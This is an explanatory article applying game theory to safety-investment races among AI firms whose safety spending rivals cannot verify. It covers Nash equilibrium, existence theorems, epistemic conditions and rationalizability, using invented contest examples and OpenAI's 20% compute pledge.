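# Solution concepts for safety-investment races when rivals' investments cannot be verified

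## The race, the hidden investment and two examples

In a safety-investment race, several firms compete to be first with a technology that could cause a disaster. A firm's safety investment is the money, staff and equipment it chooses to devote to lowering the risk of disaster instead of developing faster. The example that most concerns researchers at present is advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where a handful of companies compete to build more capable systems. These companies can see each other's products and prices, but they know much less about how their rivals divide researchers and chips between making systems powerful and making them safe. A safety investment is unverifiable when rivals cannot reliably check it, either before or after they choose their own.

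Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A solution concept is a rule for predicting what the participants in a game will choose. The best known is Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. Other solution concepts assume less about what the participants believe about one another, and they usually rule out fewer choices. Which one suits a race depends on what the firms can know about each other, and they know little when safety spending is hidden.

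### Speed and safety on one budget

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, set out the economic argument for expecting a race. Safety takes money and time, because a firm has to curate data, test its systems, study their likely effects on society and sometimes do new technical research before it can vouch for them. If the same resources could have produced a less constrained system sooner, this work delays the firm. How much the delay matters depends on the value of being first. An early firm can patent its inventions or keep them secret, make it harder for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before others do. Where these advantages are large, competition gives each firm a reason to invest less in safety than it would without competitors.

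Most industries have incentives that counteract this, because customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages and regulators set standards. Askell and colleagues think these incentives also exist for AI companies but appear weaker. Customers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, so they cannot pay more for a safer one. Some of the harm from an accident also falls on people who never bought the product.

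The argument depends on a first-mover advantage, which may not exist. Late entrants can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes in the market and wait until the law has settled. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this and offer their analysis as a study of pessimistic scenarios, those with at least a moderate first-mover advantage. They also point out that firms may compete indefinitely to stay ahead, in which case the incentive to hurry is greatest when the gap between them is small.

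Others put the case more strongly. Associated Press' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a court in California that the first company to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at many tasks, "would have a very big advantage" and a growing lead. His testimony is weak evidence about how the race would end, because he was a paid expert witness for Elon Musk in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and was giving an opinion about a technology that does not yet exist in the form he described. But a firm whose managers agree with Russell will value speed highly whether or not he is right.

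In AI, safety and development draw on the same budget, much of which is computing time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported in August of that year that OpenAI had started to monitor its riskiest work more closely, which added about 20% to the computing that work required. OpenAI had also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its research systems, and it was still holding back its largest planned training run. Its competitor Anthropic said that it saw no need to slow down. The 20% is OpenAI's own figure and applies only to the monitored work, so it does not show what share of the whole budget goes to safety, but it gives a sense of how much computing a safety measure can take from development. Some safety work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, which reduces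 the trade-off, but a firm still has to choose between safety and development when they compete for chips or time.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

A game consists of players (here, firms), the strategies open to them and the payoffs that result. A strategy specifies what a player will do in every situation where it may have to choose. If a firm chooses once and learns nothing about its rival beforehand, its strategy is a level of safety investment. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome. When the outcome depends on chance, players compare expected payoffs, the averages of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

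A firm's payoffs can include more than profit. If its managers dread a catastrophe, that dread belongs in the payoffs along with revenue. Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit, though they do not find this plausible. They regard it as something like a worst case, because the other motives of people in AI companies, such as a wish to benefit others and not harm them, will rarely push against caution.

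A firm that cannot see what its rival has chosen must form some view of it. The firm's conjecture is its probability distribution over its rival's choices: it might give a probability of 70% to the rival's spending nothing on safety and 30% to its spending a great deal. A best reply is a choice that gives the firm its highest expected payoff under its conjecture. In symbols, let *u*(*s*, *t*) be the firm's payoff when it chooses *s* and its rival chooses *t*, and let *p*(*t*) be the probability that the firm attaches to *t*. A best reply is then any *s* for which the sum

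Σₜ *p*(*t*) *u*(*s*, *t*)

is as large as possible. There can be more than one, and a different conjecture will often have a different best reply.

A strategy is strictly dominated if another strategy gives the player a higher payoff whatever the rival does. Suppose a firm can buy the same safety test, with the same delay, from two suppliers at different prices. Paying the higher price is strictly dominated, so the firm can rule it out whatever it conjectures about its rival.

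A player may also use a mixed strategy, which is a random choice among strategies with set probabilities, such as a coin toss between spending nothing on safety and spending the maximum. Few firms set their budgets at random, and many game theorists prefer to read the probabilities as other players' beliefs about what the firm will do. A strategy is also strictly dominated if some mixture of other strategies has a higher expected payoff against everything the rival might do.

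### What a rival can see, prove and enforce

An investment is observable if a rival sees it. It is verifiable if somebody can prove it to a third party such as a court, and enforceable if a contract can rest on it, so that a firm has to pay if it fails to invest as agreed. An investment can have some of these properties without the others. A researcher who changes jobs may tell her new employer how many chips her old safety team had. The new employer then has a fair idea of the number but cannot prove it in court. Such hearsay is unreliable, so an investment that rivals know about only in this way counts as unverifiable. If an accountant certified the number, the investment would be verifiable, but it would not be enforceable unless a contract or law attached a consequence to it.

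A pledge that OpenAI made in 2023 lacked all three properties. On 5 July, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team for research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, for systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute means computing power) to this problem. The announcement included no method for counting the 20% and no way for outsiders to check it.

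The team lasted less than a year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had disbanded it. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to the promised share. They said it relied on the company's ordinary quarterly allocation and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for more chips. These sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, so the report gives only one side. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, gave the sources' account some support when he wrote publicly after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

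One of Kahn's sources added that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing up to May 2024 without breaking the promise, and even an outsider with full access to the accounts could not have proved a breach before the summer of 2027.

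In July 2024 five members of the US Senate (2024) wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would honour the commitment and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources it was devoting to safety research. The company replied that it would continue to uphold the promise, which BNN Bloomberg (2024) paraphrased as 20% for "safety-related research over multiple years". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then wrote of at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post that NDTV (2024) reproduced. Safety efforts are a wider category than the alignment of superintelligent systems, so the 20% is easier to reach. In OpenAI's defence, the original announcement had said that many teams would contribute.

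Accounts differ even on when the team ended. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported testimony by Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, that she learned at the end of 2024 that the company would close both her own team and the Superalignment team. Kahn was writing at the time of the events, so his date of May 2024 is more likely for Superalignment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has since announced a November 2026 pilot in which four outside organisations assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but that came more than three years after the pledge.

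A competitor setting its own safety budget in the autumn of 2023 could read OpenAI's announcement but could not see how many chips the new team was getting, and it had no contract under which to complain. It had to set its budget based on a conjecture about how many chips the team had.

This is why game theorists would treat such a race as a simultaneous-move game even if the firms choose months apart. In such a game, each player chooses without knowing what the others have chosen. Suppose firm A sets its safety budget in January, firm B sets its own in June, and each can pick one of three levels. If B can see A's level, a strategy for B specifies a response to each of A's three possible levels, so B has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 strategies. If B cannot see A's level, it cannot make its own level depend on A's, so it has only three strategies, the same number as if both firms had chosen at the same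 moment.

When its budget is hidden, Firm A also loses a way to influence B. If B could see the budget, A could spend heavily on safety in January partly to change what B does in June. Announcing the budget is a poor substitute, because a firm that had spent nothing could make the same announcement. Hidden and simultaneous choices are no longer equivalent if reliable news of A's budget reaches B before June, or if A releases a product from which B can work out how much care went into it.

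### Three kinds of uncertainty

Strategic uncertainty means not knowing what a rival will do, even when one knows its options and payoffs. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, both players know the rules and the stakes, but neither knows what the other will show. Similarly, a firm in a race may know its rival's costs and ambitions in detail and still be unsure whether the rival will cut its safety budget, particularly if that decision depends on what the rival expects the firm to do.

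Payoff uncertainty means not knowing a rival's costs, capability, aims or view of the risk. One laboratory may not know whether another's managers put the chance of disaster at one in ten or one in a thousand, or how close they are to a working system. Payoff uncertainty and strategic uncertainty often occur together, but they call for different remedies. If an inspector published every firm's safety budget before its rivals chose theirs, this would remove the strategic uncertainty about those budgets, but firms might still not know each other's motives. Frank conversations among chief executives could reveal their motives while leaving the budgets uncertain.

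A firm faces ambiguity when it cannot express its uncertainty as a single probability distribution. The uncertainty may be about a rival's choice, its payoffs or both. Suppose a firm would invest heavily in safety if it thought its rival was at least 50% likely to be doing the same. If the firm can only place that probability between 20% and 80%, it has no single conjecture in the sense defined above, so it cannot decide by maximising expected payoff.

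Some theorists doubt that probabilities are the right way to describe strategic uncertainty. The practice comes from Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, in which one person assigns probabilities to unknown states of nature, such as the weather. Robert Aumann extended it to games in 1987 by letting each player treat the other players as nature. Frahm (2018), in *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium*, objects that this reduces strategic uncertainty to imperfect information, as if the rival's choice were a fact the player had not seen. He argues that Savage's theory requires the consequences of an act to depend only on what the person knows and does, not on what he would have done had he known something else, and that games with imperfect information violate this condition.

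Frahm illustrates a violation with a being who can foresee a person's choices and who tosses a coin. On heads, it rewards the person for choosing an honest life, but only if he would also have chosen honesty on tails. On tails, it rewards dishonesty, but only if he would also have chosen dishonesty on heads. The person therefore cannot work out the best choice after heads without considering what he would choose after tails. Whether ordinary rivals resemble this being is open to dispute. Frahm's is a minority position, and the usual solution concepts still let a player assign probabilities to a rival's choices.

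### Two invented races

Both of the following games are inventions for the purpose of illustration. Their numbers do not come from data on any firm or industry.

In the contest example, two firms have equal budgets. One firm puts a share *x* of its budget into speed and the remaining 1 − *x* into safety, where *x* can be any number from 0 to 1, and its rival puts a share *y* into speed. The firm wins the race with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). If neither firm spends anything on speed, this fraction has no value, and by convention each then wins with probability one half. A win pays 1 if no disaster follows, which has probability 1 − *x*, and every other outcome pays 0. Multiplying the chance of winning by the chance of avoiding disaster gives the firm's expected payoff:

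*x*(1 − *x*)/(*x* + *y*).

The rival's payoff has the same form with *x* and *y* exchanged. Suppose both firms put 0.2 of their budgets into speed. Each wins half the time and avoids disaster in 80% of its wins, so each has an expected payoff of 0.4. If one firm raises its share to 0.3, its chance of winning rises to 60% and its chance of avoiding disaster after a win falls to 70%, so its expected payoff rises to 0.42. Its rival's expected payoff drops to 0.32. If the rival then raises its share to 0.3 as well, each firm has an expected payoff of 0.35, and the probability of disaster is 30%, up from the original 20%.

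The example leaves out a good deal to keep the formula short enough to check by hand. Only the winner's technology can cause a disaster, and a loser gets 0 whether or not one happens, so a firm that has lost has no reason to care how safe its rival is. Real firms presumably do care, because their staff would have to live through the same catastrophe. The example also makes the extreme assumption that a firm that spends its whole budget on speed is certain to cause a disaster if it wins.

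The three-level example has two firms, a leader A and a laggard B. Each chooses no, some or full safety investment. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B: None | B: Some | B: Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: None** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 2, 0 |
| **A: Some** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **A: Full** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 5, 5 |

As long as both firms stay below full safety, A wants to match B's level and B wants to differ from A's. If they choose the same level, A's head start decides the race, and A gets 3 to B's 1. B does better when the levels differ, because it can present itself as the careful alternative if A spends nothing on safety, or drop its own precautions and overtake if A takes some care. If both firms choose full safety, customers trust the technology, the market is large and each firm gets 5, the highest payoff in the table. If only one does, it falls out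 of the race and gets 0, while the other gets 2 from a smaller market with more suspicious customers.

A's best reply depends on its conjecture about B. If A thinks B will choose None with probability 50%, Some with 30% and Full with 20%, its expected payoff from None is 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.2. Its expected payoff is 1.8 from Some and 1 from Full, so None is its best reply. If A instead thinks the probabilities are 25% for None, 25% for Some and 50% for Full, its expected payoff is 2.5 from Full and 2 from each of the other levels, so Full is its best reply.

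If B could see that A had chosen Full, B would get 5 by also choosing Full and 2 by choosing anything else, so A would have a good reason to invest early and openly. When B cannot check A's investment, it has to choose based on what it expects A to have done.

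## Nash equilibrium: when it exists and what firms must believe

When firms cannot check each other's investments, nothing guarantees that what each expects of the other fits what the other does. Nash equilibrium is the solution concept that assumes it does fit. Let *u*(*s*, *t*) and *v*(*s*, *t*) be the payoffs of two firms when the first chooses *s* and the second chooses *t*. The pair (*s*\*, *t*\*) is a Nash equilibrium if

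*u*(*s*\*, *t*\*) ≥ *u*(*s*, *t*\*) for every *s*, and *v*(*s*\*, *t*\*) ≥ *v*(*s*\*, *t*) for every *t*.

In a Nash equilibrium, each firm's strategy is a best reply to the other's. The equilibrium is strict if each firm would do worse by switching to any other strategy. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave the definition for any finite number of players who act without communicating or forming coalitions. He allowed mixed strategies and pointed out that a player in equilibrium gives positive probability only to pure strategies that are best replies. A firm that randomises between two investment levels must therefore expect the same payoff from both, which makes it possible to find mixed equilibria by hand.

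### The equilibria of the three-level example

In the three-level example, (Full, Full) is a strict equilibrium, because a firm that deviated would get 2 instead of 5. No other pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. If both firms choose None, B prefers to switch to Some, and A then prefers to follow. Once both choose Some, B prefers to go back to None, and A again prefers to follow, which returns both firms to None.

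There are two mixed equilibria. In one, each firm chooses None and Some with probability 1/2 each. Each firm then expects 2 from None, 2 from Some and 0 from Full, so it has no reason to change. To find the other, let B choose None, Some and Full with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*. A expects 3*a* + *b* + 2*c* from None and *a* + 3*b* + 2*c* from Some, which are equal only if *a* = *b*. A expects 5*c* from Full, which equals the other two only if 4*a* = 3*c*. Since the probabilities add up to 1, *a* and *b* are 0.3 and *c* is 0.4. B's payoffs give the same equations for A's probabilities, so both firms use this mixture and expect 2.

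The game thus has three equilibria, one worth 5 to each firm and two worth 2. Nash called a game solvable only if every combination of the players' equilibrium strategies is also an equilibrium, and this game does not meet that condition. If A plays its strategy from (Full, Full) while B plays its strategy from the even mixture, A gets 0, and the firms are not in equilibrium, even though each is playing an equilibrium strategy.

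### Actions and conjectures

In the older interpretation, an equilibrium describes players' actions, including any deliberate randomization. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) mainly uses a newer interpretation, in which the probabilities in a player's mixed strategy are the other players' conjectures about what that player will do. The even mixture of None and Some then means that A thinks B is equally likely to choose either, and B thinks the same of A.

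This reading suits hidden budgets, since each firm has one safety budget, which its rival can only guess. But the prediction is weaker, because the even mixture is compatible with all four combinations of None and Some and rules out only Full. If an auditor later found that both firms had chosen None, their actions would not be in equilibrium, since B would have done better with Some, but their conjectures could still have been. For pure equilibria such as (Full, Full), the two readings agree, because each firm is certain of the other's choice and right about it.

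### When an equilibrium exists

Nash proved that every finite game, meaning one with finitely many players and pure strategies, has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. His proof defines an adjustment that starts from any combination of mixed strategies and, for each player, shifts some probability towards every pure strategy that would give a higher payoff than the player's current mixture, in proportion to the gain. Small changes in the starting combination produce only small changes in the adjusted one. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, an adjustment of this kind must leave at least one combination unchanged. At that combination, no player can get a higher payoff by switching to a pure strategy, so it is an equilibrium.

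The contest example is not finite, because a firm can choose any share of its budget from 0 to 1. For such games theorists usually start from a result that Gerard Debreu, Irving Glicksberg and Ky Fan published separately in 1952. As *On the existence of pure-strategy perfect equilibrium in discontinuous games* summarises it, a game that is compact, continuous and quasiconcave has an equilibrium in pure strategies. The result also requires convex strategy sets. Each condition blocks a different way for equilibrium to fail:

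- A strategy set is compact, for a single number such as a budget share, if it has limits and includes them. If a firm could choose any speed below 1 but not 1 itself, and more speed were always better, it would have no best choice.
- A strategy set is convex if it has no gaps. Without Full, the firms in the three-level example have two isolated levels to choose from, and they chase each other between them without end.
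- A payoff is continuous if a small change in anybody's choice changes it only a little.
- A payoff is quasiconcave in a firm's own choice if it never falls and then rises again as the firm moves in one direction. With two separate peaks, a firm's best reply could leap from one to the other as its rival's choice changed, and skip the point at which the two firms' choices would have been consistent.

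*A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (Glicksberg, 1952) also shows that compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs guarantee a mixed-strategy equilibrium. Gaps and double peaks then don't rule out an equilibrium, since a firm can randomise across them.

### Races in which the winner takes all

Races tend to violate the continuity condition. *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (Reny, 2020) gives examples from elsewhere in economics. A shop that sells the same product as its neighbour loses its customers as soon as its price rises above the neighbour's, and a politician's payoff jumps when one more vote wins the election.

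Suppose we change the contest example so that the faster firm always wins. A firm with speed share *x* gets 1 − *x* if its rival is slower, half of that if they tie, and 0 if its rival is faster. If both choose 0.2, each gets 0.4. A firm that raises its share to 0.201 almost doubles its payoff, to 0.799. Because of this jump, neither Nash's theorem nor Glicksberg's applies.

Later theorems recover much of what is lost. Reny shows that a compact, convex, bounded and quasiconcave game still has a pure equilibrium if it meets two further conditions. The first is payoff security, meaning that each player can guarantee itself nearly its present payoff even if the others change their choices slightly. The second is that whenever one player's payoff drops at a jump, some other player's rises. In the winner-take-all race, a firm can secure its payoff by adding a little speed. The two firms' payoffs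 add up to one minus the larger speed share, which never jumps, so whatever one firm loses at a tie the other gains.

The race therefore has an equilibrium, but only when both firms put everything into speed, get nothing and make disaster certain. If they tie at any speed below 1, either firm gains by going slightly faster. If their speeds differ, the faster firm gains by slowing down towards its rival. The equilibrium is weak, because a firm that slowed down alone would also get nothing and so has no reason to stay at full speed. But if both slowed down, each would have a reason to speed up again.

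In some games, both players' payoffs can drop at the same jump. Reny finds this in a sealed-bid auction where the higher bidder wins and pays its bid. *On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria* (Reny, 1999) introduced a more general condition that covers such cases. Whenever players' choices approach a combination that is not an equilibrium, at least one player must have a strategy that gives it strictly more than the payoff it was approaching, even if the others deviate slightly from that combination.

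Other races have no pure equilibrium. Suppose each firm pays for its speed whether or not it wins, so a firm that spends a share *x* on speed gets 1 − *x* if it wins and −*x* if it loses. A firm that expects to lose should spend nothing on speed, but then its rival needs very little speed to win, and the firm can overtake it by spending slightly more. The firm's payoff therefore has two peaks, one at zero and one just above the rival's share. Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin proved in 1986 that many games of this type have mixed equilibria. As Reny describes their theorem, payoffs may jump only where players' choices stand in some fixed relation, such as a tie, and the total payoff must not drop at a jump. The theorem also places a milder condition on how each player's payoff depends on its own choice. In this race's equilibrium, each firm draws its share uniformly at random between 0 and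 1. A share of *x* then wins with probability *x* and costs *x*, so every share has an expected payoff of 0. Each firm gains from hiding its budget, because a rival that knew the budget could always spend slightly more and win.

### The equilibrium of the contest example

In the original contest example extra speed raises the chance of winning gradually, and payoffs jump only where both shares are 0. Reny's two conditions hold there too, so a pure equilibrium exists. To find it, rewrite a firm's expected payoff *x*(1 − *x*)/(*x* + *y*) as

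1 + *y* − *x* − *y*(1 + *y*)/(*x* + *y*).

A small increase in *x* changes this at the rate −1 + *y*(1 + *y*)/(*x* + *y*)². The payoff is highest where the rate is zero, that is, where (*x* + *y*)² = *y*² + *y*. The best reply to a share *y* above 0 is therefore

*x* = √(*y*² + *y*) − *y*.

If the rival puts 0.2 into speed, for example, the best reply is about 0.29. In equilibrium the rival is making a best reply too, so (*x* + *y*)² also equals *x*² + *x*. Both conditions hold only if *x* = *y*, and then 4*x*² = *x*² + *x*, which gives *x* = 1/3. There is no mixed equilibrium, because the payoff has a single peak whatever the firm conjectures, so the firm never has two best replies to randomise between.

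Each firm puts a third of its budget into speed, the probability of disaster is 1/3, and each firm's expected payoff is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. If both put almost everything into safety, each would get nearly 1/2, with almost no risk of disaster. Both firms prefer that outcome, but neither would keep to it, because a firm can nearly guarantee victory with a small investment in speed when its rival invests almost nothing in it.

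The same formula works for *n* firms if *y* is the sum of the rivals' shares. When all firms choose the same share, this gives *x* = (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1), and each firm's expected payoff is 1/(2*n* − 1).

| Number of firms | Speed share, and probability of disaster | Each firm's payoff | Each firm's payoff if none invests in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
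| 5 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

More competitors make the race more dangerous, but the probability of disaster never reaches 1/2. In the winner-take-all version, two firms were enough to make disaster certain. The danger here depends far more on how strongly a little extra speed affects the chance of winning than on the number of firms, and a modeller has to assume the strength of that effect.

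In this example, a firm that is certain its rival has chosen a speed of 0 has no best reply. With a share of 0 it gets 1/2, and with any positive share *x* it wins for certain and gets 1 − *x*. Any positive share is therefore worse than a smaller positive one, and 0 is worse than any positive share below 1/2. The equilibrium is unaffected, since neither firm expects a speed of 0. The missing best reply matters for solution concepts that specify what a firm would do under every possible conjecture.

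The discontinuity in payoffs is easy to remove. If every firm must put at least 0.01 of its budget into speed, perhaps because a company that develops nothing is not in the race, payoffs are continuous throughout and the 1952 theorem applies directly. The best reply to a rival that puts in 0.01 is to put in about 0.09, which gives an expected payoff of 0.82. In equilibrium, each firm still puts 1/3 of its budget into speed.

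### What two firms must know

An existence theorem shows that a game has an equilibrium but gives no reason to think that firms will play one. Aumann and Brandenburger ask what players would have to know for them to be in equilibrium. By "know" they mean "give probability 1 to", so a firm can know something without being able to prove it. Something is mutually known if every player knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

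If each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others have chosen, then their choices form a Nash equilibrium, because each player makes a best reply to the others' choices. The players need not believe that the others are rational. For example, suppose two players each get 2 if both choose one action, 1 if both choose another, and 0 if their choices differ. If both choose the action that gives them 1, each certain that the other will do the same, they are in equilibrium even if one of them thinks it 50% likely that the other is acting irrationally.

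This observation is of little use when investments are hidden, because a firm cannot check its rival's choice. Aumann had earlier written, in a passage Frahm quotes, that assuming players know each other's strategies "appears rather restrictive".

The main result for two players is that their conjectures about each other form a Nash equilibrium if they mutually know both payoff functions, that both players are rational, and what each conjectures about the other. Suppose B thinks A might choose a particular action. B knows that A is rational, what A's payoffs are and what A expects B to do, so B must think that this action is a best reply to A's conjecture. The same holds for every action that A thinks B might choose. Two conjectures are in equilibrium when both of these conditions hold.

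The three-level example shows how the argument excludes other conjectures. Suppose A is certain that B will choose None, and B is certain that A will choose None. B's best reply to None is Some. If A knew B's payoffs, B's rationality and B's conjecture, A would expect B to choose Some. Both firms can hold these conjectures only if A lacks at least one of these pieces of knowledge.

For two players, one level of knowledge is enough for Nash equilibrium. Many theorists had supposed that it needed common knowledge of the game, of rationality or of the strategies, and Aumann and Brandenburger withdraw their own earlier statements to this effect. They also report that the premises cannot be weakened much: it is not enough that the players are rational without knowing it of each other, or that each knows only its own payoffs. The premises are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach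 an equilibrium by accident.

### Three or more firms

With three firms, A and B may hold different conjectures about C, and then it is unclear which conjecture the equilibrium should contain. Aumann and Brandenburger add two requirements. The firms must have a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. Their conjectures must also be common knowledge, and no finite number of levels of mutual knowledge is enough.

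These requirements do more than make the firms agree about each other, because agreement alone does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium. An example from Aumann and Brandenburger, adapted here to a race, shows why. Firms A and B are each choosing between None and Some, and everybody thinks each is equally likely to choose either. Firm C can take a safe project worth 2, or a gamble that pays 3 if A and B choose the same level and 0 if they do not. If A and B choose independently, they match half the time, so the gamble is worth 1.5 and C should take the safe project. But C may think its rivals' choices are correlated and will match with probability 3/4. Then the gamble is worth 2.25, and C takes it. All three firms are rational and agree about how likely each firm is to make each choice, but C's choice is not part of any Nash equilibrium.

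C's conjecture is reasonable. Competing laboratories hire from the same pool of researchers and react to the same news, so a competitor has reason to think its rivals will cut their safety budgets at the same time. Ruling out such a conjecture requires both a common prior and common knowledge of conjectures, which together imply that each player treats the others' choices as independent.

### Could firms with hidden investments meet these conditions?

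Mutual knowledge of rationality is the least troublesome premise. It requires only that each firm be certain the other maximises its expected payoff given its conjecture, whatever its goals are. A large company may not maximise any payoff, because its founders, investors and safety staff can want different things and its budget may be a compromise among them. Still, a rival could reasonably treat it as approximately rational.

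Payoffs are harder to know. A competitor can estimate a firm's revenue and perhaps its costs, but can rarely be certain how the firm's managers judge the danger. Theorists handle this uncertainty with Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each firm has beliefs about its rival's payoffs as well as its choice.

Hidden investment most weakens the premise that firms know each other's conjectures. To know firm A's conjecture, firm B must know what A believes about B's hidden safety spending, and that belief is even harder to observe than A's own spending, which is also hidden. Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate how someone could know another's conjecture with the example of a woman buying a car. She knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and she knows what they show, so she knows what he expects of her. They add that they do not want to make too much of the example. It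 works because there are many car buyers and each salesman deals with them repeatedly, whereas a race to build a new technology has only a handful of firms and no statistics from past races.

A firm could tell its rival what it expects, but the rival would have to believe it. In the contest example, each firm does better when its rival is slower, and the rival's best reply is slower when it thinks the firm is slow. So every firm gains if others think it more careful than it is. It will want to announce a large safety budget and say that it expects the same of others, because admitting that it expects a fast rival would reveal that it plans to be fast.

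A common prior is a separate requirement, under which firms' beliefs differ only because their information differs. Suppose two laboratories have read the same papers and shared all their test results, but one puts the chance of disaster at one in ten and the other at one in a thousand. Their disagreement doesn't come from information, so they have no common prior about the danger. Such disagreement is likely wherever people must judge the risk of something that has never happened. Common knowledge of conjectures is more demanding than the mutual knowledge that two firms need, and even mutual knowledge seems out of reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* mentions weaker notions, such as approximate common knowledge, as more plausible where the strict version seems impossible, but Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem is stated for the strict version.

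### Other reasons to expect an equilibrium

Economists tend to defend Nash equilibrium by saying that players learn to reach it, and seldom by claiming that players satisfy these premises. In the contest example, this would work if firms could see each other's budgets. Suppose a firm sees its rival at 0.2 and moves to 0.29. The rival responds with 0.32, and the firm then moves to 0.33, so within three moves both are close to 1/3. In the three-level example, the same process can cycle without settling, because A keeps following B between None and Some for as long as neither tries Full.

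When budgets are hidden, firms mostly see only who won. A firm at 1/3 wins 50% of the time against a rival at 1/3 and 62.5% of the time against a rival at 0.2, so it would need many races to tell which rival it faces. A race that ends in catastrophe may not be repeated. Learning is more plausible for small, frequent decisions, such as how long to test each new version of a product, if firms later learn what their rivals did.

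Another defence applies when a game has only one equilibrium. If a theory of rational play recommends one choice to each firm, and the firms have no reason to ignore it, it must recommend the equilibrium, and clever firms could work this out. But this assumes that such a recommendation exists. If Full is removed from the three-level example, the only equilibrium is the even mixture of None and Some, yet A may be certain that B will choose None. A can explain this by supposing that B expects Some, and can explain that expectation in turn, without ever calling anyone irrational. The defence works better in the contest example. Given the minimum speed, repeatedly deleting choices that no remaining conjecture could justify leaves only 1/3, so the prediction follows from rationality and doesn't rely on uniqueness alone, which would not have been enough.

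Where there are several equilibria, one may be a focal point, a combination that stands out so clearly that everyone expects it. (Full, Full) is the natural candidate in the three-level example, since it gives both firms more than any other outcome. But a firm that chooses Full gets 0 if its rival chooses anything else. A firm that thinks None and Some are equally likely should choose Full only if it thinks the probability that its rival will choose Full is at least 40%. If it is certain that a rival who does not choose Full will choose None, the threshold is 50%. A firm whose confidence is below the threshold will invest less, even if it wishes that both would choose Full.

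One of Nash's examples has two pure equilibria, one with payoffs of 1 and 2 for the two players and the other with payoffs of 2 and 1. He remarks that empirical tests showed a tendency towards the first, but he gives no numbers and does not describe the tests. Caution might explain the tendency, because each player's action in that equilibrium has a worst payoff of −1, compared with −4 for the alternative. If so, caution would also count against (Full, Full), because the worst payoff from Full is 0, compared with 1 from None or Some. The comparison is imperfect, since neither of Nash's equilibria was better for both players.

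A public norm could give firms the confidence that a focal point does not. If an industry declares that every firm should choose Full, and each firm expects the others to comply, then complying is its best reply and no inspector is needed. Driving on the right works this way. But a norm can only select an equilibrium that the game already has. Suppose the firms in the contest example agree to put no more than 0.1 into speed. If both put in 0.1, each gets 0.45. A firm that secretly raises its share to 0.23 gets about 0.54 and leaves its rival with 0.27. Since nobody can see the change, the norm gives the firm no reason to hold back.

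A norm must also be clear enough for firms to know how to comply. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power, but so vaguely that rivals who had all read the promise could still have formed quite different conjectures about how much OpenAI was spending.

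## Rationalizability: what follows from rationality alone

Rational firms can read a rival's vague promise differently, but some of them must then be wrong and will set their own budgets based on a mistake. Nash equilibrium rules out such mistakes, while rationalizability allows them. It requires only that a firm can explain why a rational rival might do what the firm expects.

Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce developed rationalizability independently and published it in the same issue of *Econometrica*. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, argues that a player who chooses without seeing the others' choices can only choose the best response to what he expects them to do. Nash equilibrium therefore depends on restricting what players expect, which is plausible only in some games. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, asks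 what an observer can infer about the outcome of a game from the players' rationality and their information.

A choice is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some conjecture, and if every choice that this conjecture treats as possible is itself a best reply to some conjecture the rival might hold, and so on without end. To find the rationalizable choices of firms A and B, let *A*₀ and *B*₀ be the sets of all their strategies. Then, for each *n*, let

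*A*ₙ₊₁ = the strategies in *A*ₙ that are best replies to some conjecture confined to *B*ₙ,

and define *B*ₙ₊₁ in the same way with the firms exchanged. The strategies that remain after every round are the rationalizable ones, at least in games with the properties that the contest example (with its minimum speed) and the three-level example share. Any pure strategy that a firm uses in a Nash equilibrium is among them, because the firm can justify it by expecting its rival's equilibrium strategy.

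### One speed in the contest, every level in the other game

In the contest example with a minimum speed of 0.01, the best reply to a rival's speed *y* is √(*y*² + *y*) − *y*, which rises with *y*. A firm that expects the fastest possible rival should put 0.414 of its budget into speed, and a firm that expects the slowest should put in 0.090. A firm that is unsure should choose a share between these two, because whatever the rival does, more speed lowers the firm's payoff above 0.414 and raises it below 0.090.

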